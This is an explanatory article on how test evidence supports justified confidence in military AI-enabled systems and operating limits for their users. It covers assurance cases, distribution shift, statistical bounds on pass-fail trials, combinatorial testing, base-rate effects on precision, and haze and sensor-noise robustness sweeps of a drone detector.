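# How tests justify confidence in military AI and set operating limits for its users

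## What justified confidence and operating limits mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to pick out objects in imagery, steer vehicles and sort intelligence. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, sensor, vehicle or software tool in which at least one function depends on an AI model. The US Department of Defense reported 378 uses of AI across its organisations as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Crews use such systems under different conditions from those in which testers tried them. The literature on how far test results carry over, and what users should do where they don't, is scattered across engineering standards, field trials, experiments and incident investigations. Most of the public evidence is American, and some is British.

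In a hypothetical case, an operator is watching drone video at dusk when software draws a box around a shape beside a treeline and labels it "tracked vehicle", with a confidence score of 0.91. Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, does similar work. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The operator can report the vehicle as a target, ask for a second sensor to look, or drop it. The model computes the score with the same arithmetic that produces the label, and 0.91 means "right about nine times in ten" only if tests on similar images have shown that the model's scores match how often it is right, which engineers call calibration. The operator most needs to know whether anyone tested this model on half-hidden vehicles in poor light, how well it did, and whether anyone wrote down what to do with such scenes, but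 the screen shows none of this.

### Confidence, trust and trustworthiness

Justified confidence in a system is a belief, based on evidence and argument, that it will perform as required in a stated use. If a system labels an object a tank and the operator accepts the label on a hunch, the operator lacks justified confidence, even if the object turns out to be a tank.

Trust, by contrast, is a user's willingness to rely on the machine, and it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to evidence. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, complained that defence writers used "trust" for all of these at once. He called a system trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable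 things. He added a third condition, that the people who work with the system will dependably use it correctly.

Tate included that last condition in his definition of a machine's property because a machine's safety and usefulness also depend on the people using it. A self-driving car that requires sudden, decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom may work exactly as designed and still be unsafe, because people are bad at that task. He also cited AI tools for reading medical images, which improved doctors' detection of cancers in controlled experiments. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the tools raised costs in clinical practice without improving detection rates.

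People's trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, Tate recalled, the airline publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured passengers, but it was of no use to regulators. A system can also be sound before anyone has good grounds to rely on it. Tate compared machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when builders could often put up a bridge but could not tell what load it would carry.

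The distinction matters because commanders and operators need different things from a test. In Tate's account, a commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence in the system's trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. An operator needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Test data help with both, but a test report alone will not produce appropriate reliance, because that also depends on the interface, training and familiarity with the machine.

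How much confidence is enough depends on the consequences of error. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) gave the example of a system with a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions and perhaps a higher one elsewhere. Whether a force can tolerate that rate depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. In the chapter on current practice in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), a US National Academies committee observed that crews tend to treat trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter, whereas confidence in an AI-enabled system builds gradually and varies with the task, the system's record and the user's experience of it.

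The committee defines justified confidence too loosely. Its definition starts with the certainty that direct evidence from design and operational tests can give, which is the sense used here, but it also includes how well the system can justify its decisions, which is a separate matter. A model could output a plausible reason for a wrong label, or perform very well in tests without outputting any reasons.

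### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "justified confidence" owes much of its use in American defence policy to *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress. The commission wanted agencies to develop and field AI systems "with justified confidence", but judged that existing methods for testing older systems could not provide it. It left the people in charge to decide, case by case, how much confidence in a system is enough.

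The commissioners credited the term to an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), which defined assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The three standards bodies issued a revised edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), in December 2025.

The 2019 definition is stricter than it looks because "claim" is a technical term. A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property of a system lies within given limits, with limited uncertainty, for a given period and under stated conditions. For the drone software, a claim might be that this version will label tracked vehicles correctly at least nine times in ten for the next twelve months, in daylight, over open ground and from an altitude below 3,000 metres. "The detector is 90 per cent accurate" is not a claim in this sense, because it gives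 no conditions or period. An assurance case is a structured argument that ties such claims to their evidence.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) adopted the wording soon after the office was created. In the one-page *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), Jane Pinelis, the CDAO's chief of AI assurance, said her team aimed to provide justified confidence that AI-enabled systems meet requirements and support missions "through ethical action". Like Tate, she added that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance and different evidence. By February 2024 the wording had become a mission statement. The CDAO's slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, give it as "Provide stakeholders with justified confidence that DoD AI-enabled systems meet requirements", again through ethical action, and list commanders,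 taxpayers and international allies among the stakeholders.

This was the mission of the office's Assessment and Assurance group. The CDAO as a whole describes its job on its website as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI, without mentioning justified confidence. The web page for its *AI Assurance* initiative contains only the words "Coming Soon". Faster adoption and justified confidence need not conflict, since soldiers may take up a tool faster if they have good reason to rely on it. But the emphasis has moved. The Pentagon placed the office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025, and in January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that GAO says seeks to prioritise speed.

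British writers use the same idea. The University of York's *Assurance* programme says the field aims for "justified-confidence" in how a system will behave in one particular context, achieved through safety cases built on evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, defines assurance as a compelling case for the trustworthiness of a system or algorithm.

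### Learned models and distribution shift

Engineers have had to justify confidence in software for decades, but the way software gets its rules has changed. In a hand-written program, a programmer might decide that any shape longer than six metres and warmer than the ground counts as a vehicle. A tester can read that rule, find its two thresholds and try values on either side of each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this older kind of AI as "just software" and says testers need nothing new for it.

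A learned model gets its rule from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers collect many examples, such as correctly labeled images, and run the model on them. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. Image-recognition models can have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions, and the parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. A tester who opened the file would find no threshold for length or warmth. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, makes the same contrast and warns that AI models commonly depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

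Training favours any pattern that goes with the right label in the examples. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on pale soil and cast hard shadows, the model's output may depend partly on soil and shadow. The model will do well on similar images, so its test scores will be high if the test images came from the same collection. But it may do worse when a unit deploys somewhere green and overcast.

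Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train or test a model and the data that the model receives in use. Browne and Bailey give two military examples: a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision system that was trained mostly on images of desert and struggles in jungle. An enemy can also deliberately cause a shift with camouflage. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Some shifts do little harm. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up under a shift, and it varies by model and by type of shift.

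A shift also may not show on the screen. An ordinary image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it still gives a label and a score to a kind of object that was missing from its training images, and the score may be high.

### Developmental and operational tests

Armed forces have long split testing into two stages. Engineers run developmental tests during design to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational tests come later and show whether the system works for its mission when typical users operate it under realistic conditions. For the drone software, a developmental test might measure the share of correct labels on a stored set of images. In an operational test, ordinary crews would fly the drone against a force that hides its vehicles, and testers would count the real and false targets the crews reported.

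Aircraft go through developmental testing and then operational testing. A system that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. The service fields the aircraft after it passes both, and crews can assume that the aircraft they fly matches the one the testers flew.

This sequence is harder to apply to AI. Developers retrain models as conditions change, sometimes after fielding, and a retrained model may behave differently from its predecessor even on the old test images. A test result therefore needs a version number as well as a list of conditions, and it can go out of date while the system is in service. The summary of the Air Force study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists the lack of a clear line between developmental and operational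 tests among the main differences from traditional weapons. The committee also found that operational units had neither the staff nor the equipment to monitor, retrain and recertify models.

### Operating envelopes and operating limits

An aircraft flight manual is a good example of how to set operating limits. It gives the pilot a maximum speed, a maximum load, and weather to avoid. To establish the figures, engineers calculated how the aircraft should behave, flew it at chosen speeds and weights, and compared the results with their calculations. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which evidence shows that it meets its requirement. An operating limit is an instruction based on that envelope that tells the user when not to use or rely on the system, and what to do instead. Whoever writes the limit usually leaves some margin between it and the edge of the envelope.

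According to the National Academies committee, once testers have cleared a system, aircrews in line units rely on the test results, including explicit "warnings and cautions about performance envelopes". They also rely on classroom teaching, simulators and flights. The teaching covers which critical failures to expect and how to respond to cockpit signs that a system is degrading. The committee attributed the crews' confidence to some seventy years of experience with the test community.

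Operating limits work for aircraft partly because instruments measure speed, weight and wind, so a pilot can tell at any moment whether the aircraft is within its limits. Physics also lets engineers predict behavior between test points. If an aircraft is steady at 200 knots and at 240, they have good grounds to expect it to be steady at 220, barring a resonance of a kind they know to look for. According to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's developmental test office, comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope, because the description lets them interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would supply such a description, and small changes in input often produce chaotic changes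 in output.

Some limits on the drone software could look like a pilot's. If tests showed that accuracy dropped sharply in fog, "do not rely on labels in fog" would be a usable instruction. But the real boundary may depend on some mixture of texture, contrast and viewing angle rather than on fog, darkness or altitude. That mixture may have no name, and it may be something that no instrument on the drone measures and the operator cannot see in the picture. Two frames that look alike to a person could fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the limits of these systems' competence are difficult to anticipate, and that there is little science on why, when and how they fail.

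A cautious force could limit a system's use to the conditions its testers tried. The commissioners leaned toward this approach when they suggested that experts explore labels stating the narrow task or mission for which developers had designed and tested a system. Such a limit is easy to write, but it rules out many situations in which the model would have done well. It also doesn't protect against failures within the permitted conditions that depend on a feature nobody thought to record.

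### From test result to operator

Three links connect a test to what the operator does at the treeline, and each can fail while the other two hold.

How much confidence a test justifies depends on how many trials the testers ran, how they chose the conditions, and how closely those conditions match the ones in which the system will be used. A detector's good record on daylight images justifies very little confidence in how it will perform at dusk.

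Someone has to turn what the testers learned about a system into stated limits that a crew can follow. The testers may know that the system is less accurate in low light, but the crew's manual may not mention it, or may give a warning too vague to act on.

Finally, the stated limit has to change what the operator does. The commissioners noted that people tend to over-trust or under-trust machines, depending on context. Even a clear limit on use at dusk works only if the operator remembers it, notices that the light has faded, and has time to call for the second sensor.

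## What a given number of tests can prove

Suppose testers fly the drone past 29 tracked vehicles in daylight and clear air, and the software labels all 29 correctly. A detector that misses one vehicle in twenty would still do this about 23 per cent of the time. A perfect run rules out only high failure rates, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### The zero-failure bound

Call the detector's true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians discard any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

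p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 29 trials this gives 0.098, so the test supports the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/n once n is above 30 or so. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged this rule on surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

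The 95 per cent describes the test procedure, not any one detector. A detector whose true accuracy is below 90 per cent will pass a 29-trial test less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a detector that passed is good also depends on how many of the detectors tested are bad.

Test planners usually start from the reliability they need. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the minimum number of trials as log(1 − C) / log(R), rounded up, where C is the confidence and R is the required reliability.

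| Required reliability | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. Testers would need roughly three billion runs without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). That may be possible for a small program on a fast computer, but nobody can fly a drone past three billion vehicles. Gilliam and colleagues advised anyone who needs such figures to look for a method other than pass-fail testing.

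One miss makes a large difference to what a test can prove. Twenty-nine correct results out of 30 support only 85 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Aerospace companies use this kind of calculation when they qualify people to inspect metal parts for cracks. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, describes the usual test, in which an inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has shown 90 per cent detection at 95 per cent confidence. An inspector who misses one may get 17 more cracks to find, and finding them all brings the total to 45 out of 46, which supports the same claim.

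Both figures are right if the examiner fixes the number of trials beforehand. Offering a second chance after seeing the first result loosens the standard a little. An inspector whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of finding all of the first 29 and a further 2.5 per cent chance of passing on the second attempt, or about 7 per cent altogether.

Zero-failure tests can also reject good systems. A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time will fail a 29-trial test about one time in four. Testers who want to give it a fair chance need a longer test that allows a few failures.

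All these figures assume independent trials. ASTM gives the example of drawing an ace from a pack of cards, which changes the odds on the next draw unless the dealer puts it back and shuffles. Tests on video can easily break this assumption without anyone noticing, because successive frames of one vehicle are nearly the same picture. Suppose a detector correctly labels all 300 pictures from a test that filmed ten vehicles for 30 frames each. If it recognises each vehicle either in all its frames or in none, the test contains only ten trials, and ten successes support 74 per cent reliability rather than the 99 per cent that 300 independent successes would support.

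### The cost of covering every condition

Twenty-nine successes in daylight and clear air support a claim about performance only under those conditions. Suppose the commander's mission varies in light, haze, ground cover, viewing angle and altitude, and the testers divide each factor into three levels, such as clear air, light haze and thick haze. Five factors at three levels make 3^5, or 243, combinations. At 29 failure-free trials for each combination, the testers would need 7,047 trials.

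Even then, the testers are making 243 separate claims, each with a small chance of being wrong. If the detector's true reliability were just under 90 per cent in every combination, it would still pass in about eleven of them by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that all 243 claims hold, testers can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent error equally among the claims. Each claim then needs 99.98 per cent confidence and 81 failure-free trials, which raises the total to 19,683 trials.

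Military programmes rarely have anything like that much data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, lists scarce test data among the main obstacles, especially early in development. Ruling out some conditions reduces the amount of data needed. If the force agrees not to use the detector in thick haze, 81 combinations no longer need testing.

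Testers can also draw their trials at random from the mix of conditions they expect, instead of making a separate claim about each condition. Then 299 successes support 99 per cent reliability on average across the mix. But the detector could fail every time in a scene that makes up 1 per cent of the mix without pulling the average below 99 per cent, and an enemy who discovers that scene can make it more common.

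### Combinatorial testing

Software testers faced the same explosion of combinations long before machine learning. They developed combinatorial testing, which uses a small set of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. NIST gives the example of a program with four on-off settings, which has 16 possible configurations. Five tests (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) cover all four combinations for every pair of settings.

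The savings grow with the size of the problem. Results collected in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) imply that for five factors with three levels each, 11 tests cover every pair of settings and 33 cover every triple, while testing every combination takes 243.

Records of real software faults support testing only combinations of two or three factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors triggered most failures, and combinations of more than six triggered almost none. A two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. If no failure needs more than three factors, testing every three-factor combination of values will find as many faults as testing every possible combination. NIST adds that the method cannot guarantee finding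 every defect.

That evidence comes from conventional software, where a bad pair of settings usually causes the same failure every time, so a single trial exposes it. A learned detector may be right in nine scenes with low sun and haze and wrong in the tenth. One trial of that pair would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Testers could repeat each of the 11 scenes 29 times, for 319 trials, or each of the 33 scenes 29 times, for 957. Both totals are far below 7,047, but either plan would leave more than 200 of the combinations untested.

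Combinatorial testing also suits some conditions badly. It works with sets rather than probabilities, so testers have to divide continuous quantities into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. Haze has no natural levels, and the detector might start to fail halfway through the band that the testers called "light". Failures may also depend on more factors than the array covers. For that reason, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) treats covering arrays as a supplement to other methods, such as random sampling. Its example is an image detector run on street scenes that differ only in the type and colour of a vehicle and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, which few test planners would think to list as a factor.

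*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) goes further and calls the results of combinatorial tests invalid for AI unless testers add statistics about the environment in which the system will work. This is right about reliability rates. Eleven hand-picked scenes are not a random sample, so the zero-failure bound does not apply even if the system passes all 11. But the claim is too harsh on the method as a whole, because a failure found by a covering array is real however rare the scene, and developers can act on it.

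### Why testers cannot simply interpolate

Aircraft testers face just as many combinations, but they fly only some of them, fit a formula to the results and use it to estimate performance in the rest. If performance varies smoothly, a quadratic formula in five factors has 21 coefficients: a constant, five linear terms, five squares and ten products. With a few dozen well-chosen flights, testers can then estimate performance in all 243 combinations of five factors at three levels each, and at every point in between. Statisticians call this way of planning tests "design of experiments".

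Smoothness holds for most physical systems, and engineers know most of the exceptions. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing notes that the behaviour of aircraft and shells can change abruptly near Mach 1, and that two-way voice communication deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers who know where such changes occur can put extra test points there.

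Testers of learned models usually have no theory to tell them where behaviour will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near Mach 1. The guidebook warns that bad results may be scattered throughout the range of conditions, not just at its edges. Design of experiments assumes a continuous response and estimates the likely error between test points from the variation seen at those points. If the detector works at two levels of haze but fails at one in between, the formula will miss the failure. According to the guidebook, such methods are therefore likely to overstate how predictable a learned model is and to miss its worst behaviour.

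Tests can still provide evidence about untested scenes if testers choose the test scenes at random. Random sampling does not require the model's behaviour to be smooth, so 299 successes on randomly drawn scenes still support 99 per cent reliability across the collection they came from, though they do not guarantee success on any particular scene. The guidebook similarly recommends separate tests for average and worst-case performance. Conventional designs may be good enough for the average, but for the worst case it recommends testers who hunt for failures, using each result to choose the next test, and in some cases mathematical analysis that puts a ceiling on the model's error.

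### A changed mix of conditions

A correct test result can mislead a commander if conditions occur in different proportions at the test site and in theatre. Suppose the detector labels 95 per cent of objects correctly in clear air and 50 per cent in haze. At the test site, one scene in ten is hazy, so the testers report an accuracy of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50, or 90.5 per cent. The unit then deploys to a coast where six scenes in ten are hazy, and the same detector's accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50, or 68 per cent.

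Wiesbrock shows how the same effect can lead two careful testers to disagree. A supplier promises a German customer that its software will classify photographs of cats and dogs with 90 per cent accuracy. The software actually recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the figure that matters to the customer is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have calculated it by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs in that ratio.

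Reweighting works only if the testers report each condition separately, because nobody can convert an overall figure of 90.5 per cent into one for the coast. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that average accuracy on benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, measures capability but does not show how dependably a system will work under stated operating conditions.

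The new figure is also less certain than the old one. If the test used 1,000 images and 100 of them were hazy, the 50 per cent result for haze has a margin of about ten percentage points either way. This hardly affects the average at the test site, where a tenth of the images are hazy. On the coast, where six tenths of the scenes are hazy, the estimate is 68 per cent, give or take about six points. Testers who think haze may become common should therefore collect more hazy images than the current mix would include, and give them less weight when they calculate the average.

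Reweighting also works only if haze on the coast looks like haze at the test site. It cannot account for a condition that was not tested, such as smoke from burning vehicles, because the testers have no result to weight.

### When targets are rare

The proportion of real targets among the objects in view has an even larger effect, and testers can easily overlook it because it doesn't change the detector's own error rates. A high detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that labels every object a target will find every target. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about crack inspection at NASA, whose standard requires examiners to estimate false calls on sound parts as well as detections on cracked ones.

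A hypothetical detector examines 10,000 objects. It finds 90 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of everything else.

| | Half the objects are targets | One object in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Targets detected | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of detections that are real targets | 95% | 15% |

Engineers call the bottom row precision, and it is the figure an operator needs when a box appears on the screen. It falls from 95 to 15 per cent even though the detector performs exactly as it did in the test. Test collections often contain many targets because testers need them to measure detection, but a real patrol may pass farm machinery, lorries and sheds for hours before it reaches a tank.

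Odds make the calculation easy to do by hand. The detector is 18 times as likely to respond to a target as to something else (90 divided by 5), so each detection multiplies the odds of a target by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the meaning of the 0.91 on the operator's screen depends on how common tracked vehicles are. Suppose tests had shown good calibration on a collection in which half the objects were tracked vehicles. In a district where one object in 100 is a tracked vehicle, and where vehicles and other objects look just as they did in the collection, a score of 0.91 would mean a probability of about 9 per cent that the object is a tracked vehicle.

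If a second sensor has the same error rates and errs independently, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability of a real target from 15 to 77 per cent. However, the two sensors together confirm only 81 per cent of real targets. Their errors may also not be independent, since a decoy that looks like a tank on one camera will probably look like a tank on another.

Improving the detector is harder. If one object in 100 is a target, a detector that finds 90 per cent of targets can reach 95 per cent precision only if it raises false alarms on no more than about one in 2,100 non-targets. To support that claim under the zero-failure bound, testers would have to show it about 6,260 non-targets without a single false alarm.

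Developers can make matters worse by optimising for the wrong measure. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a contractor whose payment depends on how reliably a device detects chemical attacks. The contractor therefore penalises missed attacks heavily in training, and false alarms may increase until troops can no longer use the device on real missions.

### Joining unlike evidence in an assurance case

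A commander deciding whether to field the detector has to combine trial counts with other evidence, such as an analyst's view of whether the test site resembles the theatre, or a record of what crews did in an exercise. No formula adds these together, but an assurance case can join them because its main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which can have its own kind of evidence.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed a process of this kind for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work at the CDAO, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Their cases all have the same main claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service. Developers first describe the system and its scope, define the smaller claims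 and decide what evidence each will need. They then test, fix the problems they find and test again, building up the case until the responsible people accept it. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes, including retraining.

The framework is meant to bring together evidence that safety, cybersecurity, legal and testing offices now collect separately, without setting pass marks or dictating how to test. It suggests that a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts without knowing that a doctored sensor signal could make it move dangerously, while a security team might check the software for familiar weaknesses but never try such a signal. The article on multi-fidelity testing similarly argues for combining contractor, developmental and operational tests, which different organisations run with different aims and degrees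 of realism.

The main claim in a small hypothetical case for the drone software might be that, for the next twelve months, in daylight and clear air, version 4 will draw the crew's attention to at least 90 per cent of tracked vehicles in view, and crews will not report a target on the software's label alone.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of tracked vehicles in these conditions | It found 45 of 46 separate vehicles in a trial of fixed length | Vehicles under camouflage nets |
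| Vehicles and ground at the test site resemble those in theatre | Analysts compared test images with recent reconnaissance | The comparison is a judgement, and the enemy may change equipment |
| Crews will have the version that the testers tried | Technicians matched the digital fingerprints of the two files | Any later update |
| Crews check with a second sensor before reporting | In an exercise, crews checked all 59 detections | Crews under fire may skip the check |

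The 90 per cent figure comes from the trial. It applies in the theatre only if the second and third claims are true; if either is false, the figure still holds for the test site. The fourth claim is needed because targets are rare and most labels may be false alarms. Only the first and last claims rest on counts of trials. Each has 95 per cent confidence (the 59 checks support a rate of at least 95 per cent, if they were independent), so by the Bonferroni rule both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. The analysts' judgement has no confidence figure. The table shows a commander that the case depends heavily on that judgement, which would be hard to learn from a report that gave only the score.

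### Cases written to confirm a decision

A programme office that has already decided to field the detector may write the assurance case to justify that decision. It can leave out a disappointing winter trial, or define the scope to exclude every known failure. The document will look more rigorous than a plain recommendation, and may persuade people who would have questioned one.

Under the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, developers set the criteria by which others will express their confidence, then repeat the cycle of tests and improvements until they obtain acceptance. Repetition is sensible when the improvements are real, but it also gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A detector that is right just under 90 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing one 29-trial test. If its developers make ten small changes that achieve nothing, and run a fresh test after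 each, the chance of at least one pass is about 38 per cent. If they then cite only the last test, their case will look sound because readers cannot see how many times the detector was tested.

Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, provided that someone independent has the job of challenging them. The Pentagon proposal requires a review before acceptance by "appropriate stakeholders" named in the assurance plan, but it does not say that they must be independent of the programme. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, has stricter rules. Each piece of evidence carries a grade for independence and an expiry date, testers fix their thresholds in advance, and reviewers may not treat an unresolved claim as a safe one. A safeguard counts only if someone has shown that it works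 under realistic failure. In the drone example, this rule would cast doubt on the second-sensor check until crews had tried it under pressure. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

An independent reviewer of the drone case would ask for the results of every test of every version, including the failures, and count the attempts. The reviewer would also send people to look for evidence against the claims, perhaps by parking vehicles under nets or beside barns. If the detector missed three out of ten netted vehicles, the programme would have good reason to exclude such vehicles from its claim. Those three misses would not give a failure rate for the theatre, because the searchers chose hard scenes. For the same reason, 29 failed attempts to fool the detector would show only that these searchers did not find a way with the time and ideas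 they had, not that the detector was 90 per cent reliable.

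## What laboratory robustness tests measure

Engineers cannot produce fog on demand for a test flight, so they usually test how it affects the drone's detector by adding artificial fog to existing images. They make the fog denser in steps, run the detector at each step, and plot its performance against the fog's severity. This method, called a severity sweep, works equally well for dim light, a shaking camera or water on the lens.

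A well-documented public example is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), open-source software that the American company Kitware develops for the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The CDAO set up JATIC to produce shared test software because, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, defence programmes were building their own tools with little guarantee that the tools would work together. Some other JATIC tools examine the data instead of the model. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists DataEval, which finds duplicate images, compares operational data with training data, and looks for correlations that a model could use as shortcuts, such as tanks always standing on pale soil. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Its chief said that existing programmes would continue, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization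 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### A haze test step by step

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, Kitware engineers RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrate a test on one drone photograph. They first run YOLOv11, a small, widely used detector, on the unaltered photograph. It finds five people, 15 cars, two trucks and a motorcycle, and these detections become the reference. The toolkit then adds haze at 30 levels, with a "haze factor" from 0 to 2.7. The detector processes each version, and the software compares the new detections with the reference.

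The comparison produces a mean average precision (mAP) score. A detection counts as correct if it has the same label as a reference object and the two boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. The software ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list, calculating at each step what share of the detections so far are correct and what share of the reference objects they cover. Average precision summarises the trade-off between these two shares for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

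With no haze, the score was exactly 1, as it should be. It fell almost linearly as haze increased and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small and distant objects had already disappeared at a factor of 1.0. RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest telling the programme that operations above a factor of 1.5 would need mitigation or further training of the model.

The score uses the detector's own earlier output as its reference, so a score of 1 means that the output has not changed, not that it is correct. If the detector had missed ten pedestrians in clear air, it would still have scored 1. Each class also counts equally, so losing the only motorcycle lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, as much as losing all 15 cars. A longer version of the exercise, NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, describes a rapid drop for the motorcycle class at a factor of about 0.5, but that drop reflects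 the loss of a single vehicle.

Both versions say that objects in the foreground survived longest because the simulated haze was thickest near the horizon. The published code for the sweep appears to contradict this. The code sets only the haze factor, and without a distance map the toolkit spreads the haze evenly, which amounts to lowering the contrast. The nearer objects may have lasted longer because they were bigger. A proper test would use many images, as RichardWebster and Veenhuis advise, and human-checked labels.

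They also simulated water on the lens, with up to 275 droplets. The score fell again, but less smoothly, because it also depended on where the drops landed. The detector sometimes missed an object in plain view when drops blurred the area around it. They therefore recommend repeating the test at each level with different random placements.

The shape of a curve can be more useful than any single point on it. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, a sudden drop is especially worrying because a small change in conditions causes a large loss. If the curves of two models cross, each model is better at some severities, and the choice between them depends on which severities are expected in the mission. Kitware tells testers to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. A two-point fall in accuracy might be tolerable for counting vehicles but not for identifying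 threats.

### Sensor physics and generic noise

A generic noise test adds a random number to every pixel, typically drawn from the same range in bright and dark areas. In a real camera, noise grows with brightness, because light knocks electrons loose in each pixel and the count varies at random by about its square root. Heat frees more electrons (dark current), and the circuit that reads the pixel adds an error called read noise.

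NRTK can model this chain through pyBSM, a library of imaging physics. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* uses the example of a camera at 9,000 metres pointed at a target 60 kilometres away, with a dark current of about 4,000 electrons a second and read noise of 25 electrons. In the default exposure of 30 milliseconds, dark current adds about 120 electrons. If a pixel collects 10,000 electrons from a daylight scene, the noise is √(10,000 + 120 + 25²), or about 104 electrons, and the signal is about 96 times the noise. At dusk, if the same pixel collects only 100 electrons, the noise is √(100 + 120 + 25²), or about 29 electrons, and the signal is little more than three times the noise.

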